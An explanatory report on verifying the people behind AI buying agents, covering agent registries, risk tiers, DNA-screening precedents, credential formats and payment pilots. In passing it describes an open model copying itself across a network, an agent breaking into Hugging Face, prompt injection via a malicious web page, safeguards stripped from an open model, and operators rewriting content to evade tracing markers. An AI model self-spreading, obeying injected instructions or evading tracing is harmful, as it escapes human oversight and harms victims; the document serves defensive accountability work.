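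That is a sensible way to respond to an anonymous order, but it doesn't identify the customer. For a basic website scan, the best response might be to supply it to everyone or to require proof of consent from every customer. Being suspicious of hostile agents adds little protection, because an intruder's buying agent can be polite.

### Registered corporations for agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes making identification a condition of doing business through a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, owned by humans and run by AI agents. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose their identities.

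Ordinary companies often provide less information. Arbel and colleagues point out that Delaware and Wyoming do not require a limited liability company to name its owners in its formation papers, and that federal authorities have exempted companies created in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners. A credential showing that a buying agent works for a real American company may therefore not be enough to trace the agent to a person.

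Applied to the scan, their system would work roughly as follows:

1. The firm that maintains the hotels' websites registers an A-corp. The registry records its owners and a public key that matches the corporation's private key.
2. The AI that manages the A-corp uses the private key to issue the buying agent a token. The token might permit purchases of security services up to $100 until the end of the month.
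3. The buying agent presents the token with its order.
4. The seller's software checks the signature against the registry and confirms that the purchase falls within the token's limits.
5. If the check succeeds, the selling agent can proceed, and both sides have a record that ties the order to the A-corp.

Arbel and colleagues expect each verification to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. They compare the system to the familiar certificates that web browsers use to confirm they have reached the right site. An automatic lookup could be cheap enough for a fifty-cent sale once somebody had paid to build and run the registry.

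One proposal is that the law should eventually require agents to present credentials when they take significant public actions, and require businesses to verify those credentials. Businesses that did not might become jointly liable for harm, and anyone who presented a fraudulent credential could face civil or criminal penalties.

#### Why they doubt voluntary checks

Arbel and colleagues think market demand would lead many agents to register, because businesses want to know whom they can sue. But they give four reasons why that would not be enough. Some victims, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, never choose to deal with the agent that harms them. Some agents may lie about their affiliation. Some businesses want anonymous customers because they are involved in the wrongdoing themselves. Others would prefer not to know, since checking costs money and could lose them sales.

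A hospital is in much the same position as the pedestrian when an intruder scans its website. The hospital bears the harm but has no say in whether the security company checks its customers.

They think training models to verify counterparties would not solve this, because some developers might not do it and downstream companies or users could remove the behaviour. They cite a version of an open OpenAI model from which members of the public had stripped most of the safeguards.

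This is good evidence that trained checks cannot be the only protection. They could still help an honest seller, which has no reason to strip safeguards from its model, by catching orders it had not thought to prohibit. A seller that wants to serve intruders could remove the model's safeguards and ignore the registry as well, but a legal duty would allow the authorities to punish that seller if they found it.

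#### How well the proposal would work

The registry would be most useful for tracing a customer after harm had occurred. The security company could give investigators a registered corporation's number instead of only a wallet address, and they could look up its owners in the registry. Sellers could also refuse agents that nobody is accountable for. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a similar register, cites an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model copied itself across all eight machines of a small network in four of five trials. The experimenters had made the machines trivially easy to break into. An agent that spread this way would have no registered owner, so sellers that required credentials could turn it away.

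The security company could not learn from a valid credential whether a hotel had agreed to a scan or who would receive the report. The named owner could be a front for the real customer. A thief could also pass the check with a stolen token until the A-corp revoked it. Under the proposal, the law would treat anything done with the token as the A-corp's own action, so the maintenance firm might have to answer for the thief's order.

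Another weakness is that an A-corp may have too little money to compensate victims. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so owners would normally risk only what they had put into the A-corp, and an intruder could put in just enough to pay for the scan. Existing legal doctrines sometimes let victims reach an owner's other assets, and Arbel and colleagues are open to stricter liability if it proves necessary. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach under which agents at the highest of three registration levels would post a bond. The bond would leave some money for victims but make registration more expensive for small operators.

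The proposal is less clear about privacy. Arbel and colleagues compare the credential to a payment card, which a shop can verify while the bank keeps the cardholder's details private unless the law compels disclosure. But they also say that changes in ownership would have to be recorded publicly and that A-corps would publicly tie AI actions to known humans. A journalist's agent would lose the anonymity implied by the card comparison if anyone could look up its owners. If only investigators could, the security company would learn that somebody is accountable but not who.

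Another gap is that the duty would cover AI agents but leave people who buy for themselves under today's rules. Over x402, a seller often cannot tell the two apart, so an intruder could have an agent place the order and claim that a human did it. To close this gap, a seller would have to require credentials from every buyer of the service, which would burden the people the proposal is meant to exempt.

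Blycha and colleagues argue that a register gives more protection as a larger share of agents joins it, and that this share falls whenever people deploy agents without registering them. They therefore want registration from the start. But agents already sell services to each other, and a scanning business that refused every agent without an A-corp credential today would have no agents to serve. If one country required registration, buyers could also still use sellers in other countries, unless those countries adopted compatible rules.

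The EU's existing register would not help the security company much. Providers of certain high-risk AI systems must register themselves and their systems before putting the systems on the market. According to Blycha and colleagues, the register probably does not cover most agents, and it does not control what a system does after registration.

Arbel and colleagues offer a lighter version limited to high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. This is more realistic than registering every agent, including those that only buy weather forecasts. But the boundary would have to be drawn carefully, because a general website scanner belongs to none of those industries, yet a customer might ask it to scan a hospital's site.

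## Sorting services by how much harm a wrong customer could do

A seller can go through its services one at a time, ask how much harm the wrong customer could do with each, and set the customer check accordingly. This avoids missing services that a list of high-risk industries would leave out, such as a general website scanner, whose danger depends on what it produces and who receives it.

Checking every sale in the same way would waste most of the effort. Suppose a check costs two dollars, one order in 100,000 comes from someone who means harm, and the check stops half of those orders. The seller would spend $400,000 for each harmful order it prevented. That could be worth it for a service that might help someone shut down a hospital, but not for one that translates menus. A uniform check would also have to be cheap enough to use on low-risk sales, so it would probably be too weak for dangerous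 services.

### How to assign a tier

A seller can sort its services in four steps:

1. List what the agent can deliver, which may be more than it advertises. A scanning agent built on a general language model might also write code to exploit a weakness it has found, if a customer asks. The seller should either block such requests or treat them as a separate service.
2. Estimate the worst contribution that each service could plausibly make to serious harm. This depends on how much the purchase adds to what the customer could get elsewhere, how many people it could hurt, and whether anyone could undo the damage. The typical order is a poor guide, since nearly all the orders for a dangerous service may be innocent.
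3. Ask how far the estimate depends on the customer. For AI tools used in biology, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that the risk depends on the user's expertise, intent and access to a laboratory as well as on what the tool can do.
4. Assign a tier, which determines the check.

Three tiers are probably enough for most sellers. An *open* service goes to anyone who pays. A *conditional* service requires one specific piece of evidence, or a closer look at the customer if something in the order calls for it. A *verified* service goes only to customers whose identity and line of work the seller has already established. Sellers should not offer a service that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, because no customer check can help.

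The security company's basic scan belongs in the conditional tier, and the condition is the site owner's consent. Consent matters more than the customer's identity, because a verified passport doesn't give a stranger the right to probe a hotel's site.

### How DNA suppliers decide whom to check

The fullest precedent for tiered checks comes from companies that make DNA to order. A customer sends a sequence as text, and the company makes and ships the molecule. A few sequences come from dangerous pathogens or toxins, and biosecurity specialists call these "sequences of concern".

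The US government's 2024 framework for screening such orders used a two-step check. Compliance guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) and the center's *Key Nucleic Acid Synthesis Policies* describe a process that went roughly as follows:

1. The supplier took the order and established who had placed it.
2. Software compared every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, with known sequences of concern.
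3. If nothing matched, the supplier could fill the order without investigating the customer further.
4. If something matched, the supplier had to verify that the customer was legitimate, unless the sequence was one that posed no known risk.
5. If the order still looked illegitimate, the supplier reported it.

Under the framework, DNA suppliers asked the more intrusive questions only when a customer's order gave them a reason to. Manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory print its own DNA, however, had to verify every buyer. A manufacturer cannot know at the time of sale what a machine will print, whereas a supplier of finished DNA can inspect each sequence. The same reasoning applies to agents. A security company that sold its scanning software outright would need a stricter check than one that sold individual reports, because it would no longer see which sites the customer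 scanned.

#### The law in December 2026

American screening began as voluntary good practice in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The 2024 framework made it a condition of federal research funding, but an executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and will take full effect in October 2027.

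Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describe the main changes:

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
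|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Proof of compliance | The supplier's own statement | Screening tools verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a public list of approved suppliers |
| Customer checks | Legitimacy checks for orders with sequences of concern and for machine sales | KYC verification as a condition of approval |
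| Records | Three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop machines | Checks on the buyer | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |

A researcher's institution can lose its federal funding over violations and be ineligible for more for up to five years. But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only those customers has little reason to pay for screening.

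*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a China Science Daily article based on reporting by the journal Science, describes other gaps that biosecurity researchers have pointed out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers into pieces too short to trigger screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for synthesisers cover only new machines, and many older ones remain in use. Drew Endy of Stanford questioned whether NIST would get enough money to do the work.

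A U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), would close some of these gaps. It would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, whoever funds the buyer. Suppliers would have to verify their customers' identity and legitimacy. Regulators would have to exempt clearly harmless products from customer screening, and suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record.

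The 2024 framework required a legitimacy check only if the order or product gave a reason for one, whereas the bill would require a check unless an exemption applied. The bill's default is safer for a new kind of service, because nobody may yet know what a dangerous order looks like. It also costs more until regulators have written the exemptions.

S. 3741 also addresses orders split across suppliers. Suppliers would need to be able to submit information about possible sequences of concern to a shared system, run by the Commerce Department or an independent organisation. The system could then detect pieces that no single supplier would recognise as part of a larger order. The bill requires these submissions to preserve privacy and exempts the customer information in them from public-records requests, but it does not specify the technical method.

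The Attorney General could sue suppliers that broke the rules, with damages of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. The bill and a House counterpart, H.R. 10197, were still pending in mid-November 2026. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and extend the checks to American suppliers' foreign customers.

Other governments have done less or are still deciding. Britain issued guidance on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids in October 2024, and New Zealand has been considering legislation. The European Commission included screening duties in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep selling in the United States. There is no comparable rule for agent services that could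 spread this way.

### When the order does not reveal the danger

A DNA supplier can compare an order with a list of known dangers, but Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that this method fails for AI tools that design proteins and genomes. Users can reword a request to get past a keyword filter, and comparing a design with known pathogens misses new dangers. Current software also cannot reliably predict whether an unfamiliar sequence would be toxic or cause disease. Feldman and colleagues therefore want the companies that host these tools to focus less on judging the output and more on deciding which users to trust.

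They propose three "tiers", by which they mean layers of checking that apply to every user:

1. A research institution vouches for the user. It confirms the person's identity, role and intended use, and the host decides which institutions to trust. The host also refuses anyone on government exclusion lists.
2. The host screens what the tool produces. If a result resembles part of a pathogen and the user's stated purpose does not explain it, the host can freeze the result until a person has reviewed it.
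3. The host watches behaviour over time for activity that does not fit the stated purpose. Only a human reviewer can suspend or revoke access.

For example, a researcher working on influenza vaccines has a good reason to produce sequences that resemble viral proteins, so a reviewer would let the work continue. If someone who claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes produced the same sequences, the host would investigate further.

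Their scheme also requires stricter checks for riskier models, though not through the three layers. A host could accept a wide range of institutions for a small protein model but demand proof of strong oversight for a model that designs whole genomes. The host might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research, a clean compliance record or an existing relationship. An independent researcher could get access through an institution willing to sponsor them.

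The case against relying on content is convincing for new biological designs, but it also weakens part of the proposed remedy. The second layer screens content with the same imperfect tools, and the third treats repeated flags from the second as one warning sign. A malicious user whose designs looked unlike any known pathogen could pass both. The host would then have to rely mainly on the first layer, along with any unusual patterns of use.

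Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that vouching might not stop a well-resourced state from setting up a front institution or an insider from misusing genuine credentials, and that nobody can control access to a model that users run on their own machines. They expect little inconvenience for legitimate researchers because one institutional request would usually be enough. But they have not tested the scheme on users, so its error rate is unknown. Institutions might also refuse to sponsor outsiders if they could lose their own access because of one of them.

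The argument still helps sort agent services. If the order usually reveals the danger, the seller can put the service in the conditional tier and question only the customers whose orders raise concern. Otherwise, the seller needs to check every customer. A scan requires this universal check because the hotelier and the intruder send identical orders. However, the security company cannot copy the vouching system directly, because small hotels have nothing like a university that supervises their work and can lose its own access.

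### Verified access to AI models

AI companies make a similar distinction among the users of their own models. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individual users verify their identity to use its models for security work with fewer interruptions from safeguards. Companies could request access for whole teams, and researchers who needed more permissive models had to apply to a separate, invitation-only programme. OpenAI had already announced a special access programme in 2025 that offered vetted institutions a less restricted model for biology work such as biodefence.

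These programmes put ordinary use in a lower tier and reserve the most sensitive capabilities for people with a reason to have them. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that developers of specialised biology tools also use a tiered risk framework. Because many of these developers are small, it recommends that funders offer free or cheap computing to those that follow managed-access procedures. A marketplace could similarly lower its fees for sellers that carry out the checks their services require.

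Verifying a model's users may not be enough when an approved user sells services to others. The security company might qualify for a permissive cyber model because it does legitimate defensive work. If it then used that model in an agent that sells services without checking customers, an anonymous buyer could use capabilities the developer meant only for verified users. A seller should therefore check its customers at least as strictly as the developer checked the seller, unless it limits the agent to tasks that do not need the restricted capabilities.

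### Tiers for seven services

Applied to a range of agent services, the procedure might give these results:

| Service | Tier | Check required | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Open | None | Free tools do the same work, and the customer's identity rarely changes the risk |
| Computing time | Open for small amounts, verified for large ones | Identity and ownership once total use passes a limit | One hour adds little, but a large block of advanced chips could train a dangerous model |
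| People search | Verified if results include home addresses or movements | Identity and purpose | A stalker could find someone who is hiding |
| Basic website scan | Conditional | Evidence that the site's owner agreed | The result is easy to get elsewhere, but the right to order it depends on consent |
| Search for unknown weaknesses | Verified | Identity, line of work and the owner's consent | Few sellers offer it, and an intruder could do severe damage |
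| DNA ordering | Conditional | Identity for every order, legitimacy if a sequence of concern appears | The sequence reveals many of the known dangers |
| Genome design | Verified | An accountable institution that vouches for the user | Screening may miss a dangerous new design |

A seller could reasonably disagree with some of these judgements. People search is perhaps the hardest service to place. Most customers may want to find an old friend or check a landlord, but a stalker can claim to want the same. The person who could be hurt has no part in the sale, and moving house to escape a stalker is expensive. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act provides a partial model because it requires companies that sell reports used for hiring and lending to have their customers identify themselves and certify what the reports are for.

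When an agent orders DNA for other people's agents, it is unclear whether the supplier's customer is the company behind the ordering agent or the eventual user. If the supplier verified only the company, every buyer could get DNA through it without being checked themselves. The company would need to give the supplier its customer's details, or agree with the supplier on who would check that customer. The 2026 policy allows suppliers, manufacturers and third-party vendors to meet its requirements jointly.

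### Where the sorting goes wrong

Services can become more dangerous in combination. A scan might reveal that a site runs out-of-date software, and a coding agent might then write a program to exploit it. Each seller could reasonably have put its own service in a low tier. A seller that offers both can assign a tier to the combined result, but separate sellers would have to share information about their orders. The shared system in S. 3741 would work from a list of dangerous sequences, but nobody has a comparable list of all the harmless-looking tasks that can add up to a cyberattack.

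Sellers also have a financial reason to choose the lowest tier they can defend. The security company could call a search for unknown weaknesses a "premium scan" and keep asking only for consent. For much the same reason, American DNA policy has moved away from trusting suppliers' own statements. As NTI notes, the 2026 policy acknowledges that responsible suppliers have had to compete with companies that skip safeguards. A marketplace could reduce this pressure by setting the tiers itself and sorting services by what they deliver rather than by what sellers call them. On the open web, sellers classify their own services, so the reliability of a classification depends on the seller's incentives.

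A cautious seller might instead put everything in the verified tier to protect itself from blame, and honest customers with no institution behind them would lose access to services that pose little risk. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, list goals that Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, has proposed for DNA security by 2030. The goals include having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and keeping genetic material cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. A tier system that met the first goal by sacrificing the second would give suppliers and customers a reason to avoid it.

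They also aim to keep bad actors from working out which suppliers might let an order through. Customers of agent services need to know what evidence to bring, but a detailed public rulebook would help an intruder find the weakest check. The security company could publish that it requires the owner's consent but keep private the signs that prompt a closer look. This secrecy would help less against a customer who can try many sellers at fifty cents each.

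The price of an order is a particularly poor way to assign a tier. If the security company checked customers only after they had spent $1,000, an intruder could buy 2,000 scans first, and one might be enough. The intruder could also switch to a new wallet before reaching the limit. Limits based on how the service is used are more useful, such as the number of different sites a customer scans or people it looks up, but they still depend on recognising when several wallets belong to the same customer. If a single order could do serious harm, the seller has to check the customer before the first sale, however small the payment.

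## Finding out who is behind a buying agent

A seller that has to check a customer before the first sale starts with a wallet address and an order. The security company needs only the site owner's consent for its basic scan, but it has to know who the customer is before it searches for unknown weaknesses.

### From a key to a person

Suppose a buying agent orders a search for unknown weaknesses in a hotel's website. A maintenance firm operates the agent, and the hotel is the principal. The security company could work back from the agent to the people behind the hotel in five steps:

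1. Authenticate the agent's key. The agent signs its request with a private key, and the seller checks the signature against the matching public key. The signature should cover the order and the time, so that nobody can copy it onto a different order. It proves that the sender can use the key, but not who the sender is.
2. Identify the operator. The agent presents a credential in which an issuer states that the key belongs to the maintenance firm's agent. The seller checks the issuer's signature, the expiry date and whether it trusts that issuer.
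3. Verify the delegation. The seller needs evidence that the hotel authorised the purchase, because the firm's word alone proves only that the firm wants it. Good evidence states what the agent may buy, how much it may spend and until when, and the seller can check that the hotel has not withdrawn it.
4. Establish who owns or controls the hotel, if the hotel is a company.
5. Screen the names. The seller compares the firm, the hotel and the hotel's owners with sanctions lists. It should also compare dates of birth and countries, because many people share a name with someone on a list.

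Software can do the first three steps in seconds if the credentials exist. Checking ownership takes longer and often requires documents. But the seller can save the result, so a returning customer may only have to prove that it holds the same key and that its authority is still valid.

### Tracing ownership through companies

In the United States, a bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a business customer, whether directly or through other companies. It must also identify one person with significant responsibility for running the business, such as the chief executive, even if nobody owns that much.

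When other companies own the customer, the bank multiplies the shares along each chain of ownership and adds up the results for each person. Suppose Coast Holdings owns 60% of the hotel company and Bay Investments owns 40%. Anna owns 70% of Coast and Ben owns the other 30%. Ben also owns 49% of Bay, and Carla owns 51%.

| Person | Share through Coast | Share through Bay | Total share of the hotel |
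|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% × 60% = 42% | None | 42% |
| Ben | 30% × 60% = 18% | 49% × 40% = 19.6% | 37.6% |
| Carla | None | 51% × 40% = 20.4% | 20.4% |

Anna and Ben are above the threshold. A bank that looked at each holding company separately would miss Ben, because neither of his routes reaches 25% alone.

Carla owns too little of the hotel to count by ownership alone, but her majority in Bay lets her decide how Bay votes its 40% stake. British rules count the votes a person controls as well as the shares they own, so they would include her. The American ownership test would probably leave her out.

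US sanctions rules use a different calculation. A company is off limits if sanctioned people own half or more of it, even if the company itself isn't on a sanctions list. If Anna were under sanctions, her 70% stake would put Coast off limits. Coast's 60% stake would then put the hotel off limits too, although multiplying the two stakes gives Anna only 42% of the hotel. A seller would miss this if it screened only the hotel's name or relied on the multiplied shares.

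The calculation is easy if the shareholdings are known, but a seller may have trouble finding them. Britain has a public register of people with significant control, while many American companies do not have to report their owners. US banks can generally rely on a customer's statement about its ownership unless they have reason to doubt it. They then verify the identities of the people it names. A security company could ask for a similar statement.

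Dishonest owners can get around the threshold by splitting the shares, for example among five friends with 20% each, or by putting them in someone else's name.

### What a KYAPay token contains

KYAPay is a format for "know your agent" (KYA) credentials, which verify a software agent, its operator and what the agent is authorised to do. *KYAPay Token* (Agarwal and Jones, 2026) describes the version of 16 November 2026. Agarwal works for Skyfire, which builds payment systems for agents. The format is in early use, but it is an individual proposal that the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body, has not adopted.

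A token is a signed list of fields. Its issuer is supposed to be a neutral company that has carried out KYC checks on the principal. The main fields are:

| Field | What it contains | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer's web address | The issuer's signature |
| `iat`, `exp`, `jti` | Time of issue, expiry time and serial number | The issuer's own records |
| `aud`, `tsi`, `tdm` | The seller, service and web domain that the token is for | The issuer's check if the seller has registered with it, otherwise the buyer's word |
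| `sub` | A code for this combination of principal, platform and agent | The issuer's checks on all three |
| `hid` | The principal, by default only as a code | The issuer's KYC check, or one by an outside verifier |
| `apd` | The platform that hosts the agent, including its name | A check by the issuer or an outside verifier |
| `aid` | The agent's code and name, and sometimes its internet addresses | The issuer's records, though the name does not prove what the agent does |
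| `cnf` (optional) | The agent's public key | The agent's signature on each request |
| `amt`, `cur`, `stp`, `sti` (payment tokens only) | Amount, currency, means of payment and settlement details | The issuer's check of the payment method |

The seller's software first looks up the token's issuer (`iss`) in its own list of trusted issuers. If the issuer is on the list, the software gets the issuer's public key and uses it to check the signature. It then checks that the token hasn't expired and is meant for this seller.

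By default, the seller does not learn the principal's name. The code in `hid` is different for each seller, so two sellers cannot use it to tell that they share a customer. The issuer can include a name, email address, telephone number or organisation only if the seller needs it for the transaction and the principal has agreed. The security company would therefore have to request the hotel's name before it could screen the hotel itself.

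Optional entries describe how the issuer or verifier checked the principal. `ivm` lists the methods used to verify identity, and `amr` and `auth_time` record how and when the principal last logged in or confirmed an action. `aml` lists anti-money-laundering checks. The July draft *Anti-Money Laundering Methods Values* (Agarwal, Jones and Ali, 2026) defines five of these: compliance with US sanctions, sanctions screening in general, watchlists, politically exposed people and negative news coverage. The entry doesn't include the results of the checks, and none of the five covers beneficial ownership.

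Some purchases also involve more parties than the token can identify. If the maintenance firm rents its agent from a hosting company, `apd` could name the host and `hid` could identify the firm, leaving no field for the hotel. The seller should ask whether the principal in the token is buying for itself.

The format has become stricter. Agarwal and Jones's *KYAPay Profile* (2026), the March 2026 version, required a token to include an email address but allowed it to state that nobody had verified the principal. Its sample tokens were valid for 366 days, whereas those in the November version last five minutes. Issuers may no longer include identity details they have not verified.

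A token without `cnf` is a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who has it, whereas a token with `cnf` works only if the sender also signs the request with the agent's private key. *Using KYAPay Tokens* (Agarwal, Jones and Thumma, 2026) keeps bearer tokens as the default because signing every request is burdensome and would discourage adoption. A bearer token may be acceptable for a cheap scan, but the security company should insist on a token with `cnf` for the weakness search.

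If something goes wrong later, the seller can give investigators the token's issuer and serial number. The issuer must keep records of the checks behind each token, but the November draft leaves the retention period and rules on access to local law.

### A chain from company to officer to agent

KYAPay relies on the issuer to confirm that the principal authorised the agent. Another approach is for the principal to sign the authorisation itself. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the LEI, a code that identifies an organisation in a public worldwide register. A digital version, the vLEI, lets an organisation and its officers prove their identity with signatures. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes extending this system to agents. For the hotel, it would work roughly like this:

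1. An issuer approved by GLEIF gives the hotel company a credential linked to its LEI.
2. The hotel's finance director receives a credential for that role.
3. The director signs a mandate for the buying agent, which sets out the permitted actions, spending limit, permitted sellers and expiry date.
4. The agent presents the whole chain with its order. The seller checks each signature, confirms that nobody has revoked a credential and compares the order with the mandate.

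A mandate signed by a named officer of the hotel would give the seller stronger evidence than the operator's word that the hotel had authorized the agent. But the mandate is still a proposal, with no agreed data format and no standard way for payment companies to check it.

GLEIF also discusses how long checking takes. A chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond to verify if the seller has recent copies of the issuers' keys and revocation records. Fetching them all again could take several seconds. But a seller that relies on stored copies might accept a mandate that the hotel cancelled an hour ago. The security company could use stored copies for routine scans and fetch fresh ones for a weakness search, where the customer can wait a few seconds.

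The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) register can show a hotel's parent companies, but it does not name the people who ultimately own them. Many small hotels have no LEI, since companies mostly get one to comply with financial rules.

### Card networks and public registries

Visa and Mastercard have programmes for agents that pay by card, and GLEIF reports that both have handled live transactions since December 2025. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant recognise an approved agent by its signature. Mastercard's Agent Pay issues payment credentials for agents, and its Verifiable Intent system records what the user authorised.

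These programmes keep the real card number away from the agent. Agarwal and Jones explain that the network issues a substitute with a single-use code and restricts it to one buyer, one seller and one amount. A thief could do little with it. The cardholder's bank has already carried out KYC, but the seller does not receive the bank's file, and the card might belong to the maintenance firm instead of the hotel. Card fees could also take much of a fifty-cent payment.

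ERC-8004, a standard for registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, lets anyone list an agent without approval. An entry points to a file with the agent's name, description and contact addresses. Other registries under the same standard hold customer feedback and the results of outside checks. The blockchain proves which wallet controls an entry, but not that the owner's description is accurate. An owner can also sell the entry with its reputation, or use other wallets to leave favourable feedback.

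The four kinds of evidence compare as follows:

| Evidence | Who vouches | What the seller can verify | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| KYAPay token | An issuer that has checked the principal | A trusted issuer signed an unexpired token | The quality of the issuer's checks, and that the principal is the real customer |
| GLEIF's proposed mandate | Approved issuers for the company and officer, and the officer for the agent | An officer of a registered company authorised this kind of purchase | That the agent still works as the officer intended |
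| Card-network credential | The network for the agent, and the bank for the cardholder | The network recognises the agent, and the payment is good for this sale | That the cardholder is the real customer |
| ERC-8004 entry | The owner, and anyone who leaves feedback | Which wallet controls the entry, and its public history | The description and the honesty of the feedback |

None of them shows who will use the purchase, and none reliably identifies a company's beneficial owners. The security company would still have to ask about both.

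### The pilots of November 2026

Banks and payment companies have begun testing such credentials. Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, describes two pilots.

Visa is running a live pilot with BILL and Billtrust, two companies that handle business payments. In the pilot, an agent can start payment of an invoice the buyer has approved. Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to authenticate the agent, and BILL then completes the payment.

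The other pilot, between Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card, has completed its first phase. A Hyundai Card agent managed euros in an account in Frankfurt and could request currency trades under a digitally signed mandate. A Kinexys agent checked the Hyundai Card agent's identity and authority, compared each request with the mandate, and could then make the trade, refuse it or send it to a person for review.

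Daly reports no figures on fraud, mistaken refusals or cost for either pilot. Both pilots also tested an easier problem than the security company's. Hyundai Card already had an account with Kinexys, and a buyer had approved the invoice payments before the agent acted. The pilots show that agents can use signed authority within existing business relationships, but they don't show that the same checks would expose a dishonest stranger.

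The three possible outcomes at Kinexys would suit a verified service. The security company could fill orders that clearly fall within a mandate, refuse those that clearly fall outside it, and send the rest to an employee.

### What a valid credential cannot prove

Every signature can be genuine even when the customer is a front for someone else. An intruder could pay a real maintenance firm to order the search, or persuade a friend to register a company. The credential would correctly identify the front, and an ownership check would find its legal owners but not the intruder, who owns no part of it and only wants the report.

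The holder of a valid credential could also rent it out. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people could collect long-lived tokens and resell them. Binding a token to a key prevents someone who has only the token from using it, but the holder could still sign orders for anyone who pays.

In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with attackers using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to AI models. The resale of access suggests that checking the holder of an AI model account may reveal little about who is using it. A rented identity credential would have the same weakness.

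Agarwal and colleagues note that malware on the buying agent's computer can use the agent's own key to send requests that look exactly like real ones. Tokens that expire quickly limit the damage once the owner removes the malware. Their July draft has no standard way to revoke a token early, but a seller can ask the issuer for the token's current status if the issuer offers that service.

An agent can also stop following its principal's wishes without anyone stealing its key. For example, a malicious web page might contain instructions that the agent mistakes for its own task. The principal authorised the agent when the issuer created the token, but that does not prove the principal wants this particular order.

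Sub-agents make the delegation harder to follow. The maintenance firm's agent might pass the job to another agent that specialises in buying security services. The security company might then see a credential for the specialist that does not mention the hotel. GLEIF has not settled whether a mandate should allow an agent to delegate further or whether each agent needs its own. Until there is a standard, the security company could require a signature for every handover and refuse the order if any agent claims more authority than the agent that delegated to it.

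All of this depends on honest and careful issuers. Agarwal and colleagues compare issuers to the certificate authorities that vouch for websites, but KYAPay has no equivalent audit system and no common list of approved issuers, so each seller has to decide which issuers to trust. A small seller might accept only a few well-known ones, which would exclude honest customers who use others.

### Tracing an agent back to its owner

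If a credential is false or missing, the company that hosts the buying agent's AI model may still know who pays for the account. The difficulty is finding the right account. When an AI agent broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face could see the attack but could not tell from the traffic that it came from an OpenAI evaluation. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two sides:

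1. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places distinctive markers in something the agent will read.
2. The agent passes that material to its AI model, so the markers end up in the model company's logs.
3. The investigator tells the model company what the markers were and roughly when the agent read them.
4. The company searches its logs for that period and finds the accounts whose sessions contain the markers.

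The simplest marker is a unique reference code. In tests on conversations and hacking tasks, the researchers recovered every code they planted when the operator did not filter the model's input. Ordinary web page processing sometimes removed codes before they reached the model, and an operator trying to hide could remove them deliberately.

To identify operators who try to hide, the researchers used ordinary features of the content, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. The investigator secretly picks a few features from a long list and works them into the content. The combination may be rare even though each feature is common. The model company then uses a classifier to search for sessions that contain most of the chosen features.

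The researchers tested this on synthetic conversations, real web pages and an agent that attempted 15 purpose-built hacking challenges. The results below are for five planted features. A session counted as a match if the classifier found at least three of them in a conversation, or at least four in the web and hacking tests.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
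|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the targeted attack, the operator knew the full list of possible features and rewrote any that appeared. This was very effective in conversations, which are short and show each feature in only a few places. The rewriting could also damage the agent's work. It cut the hacking agent's success rate from 39% to 17% in a run with six planted features, and from 31% to 9% in a run with seven.

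An operator who knew even more could discard every session that contained too many of the listed features. At the stricter settings the researchers chose for this test, this discarded 84% of unmarked conversations, 46% of unmarked web pages and 43% of unmarked hacking sessions.

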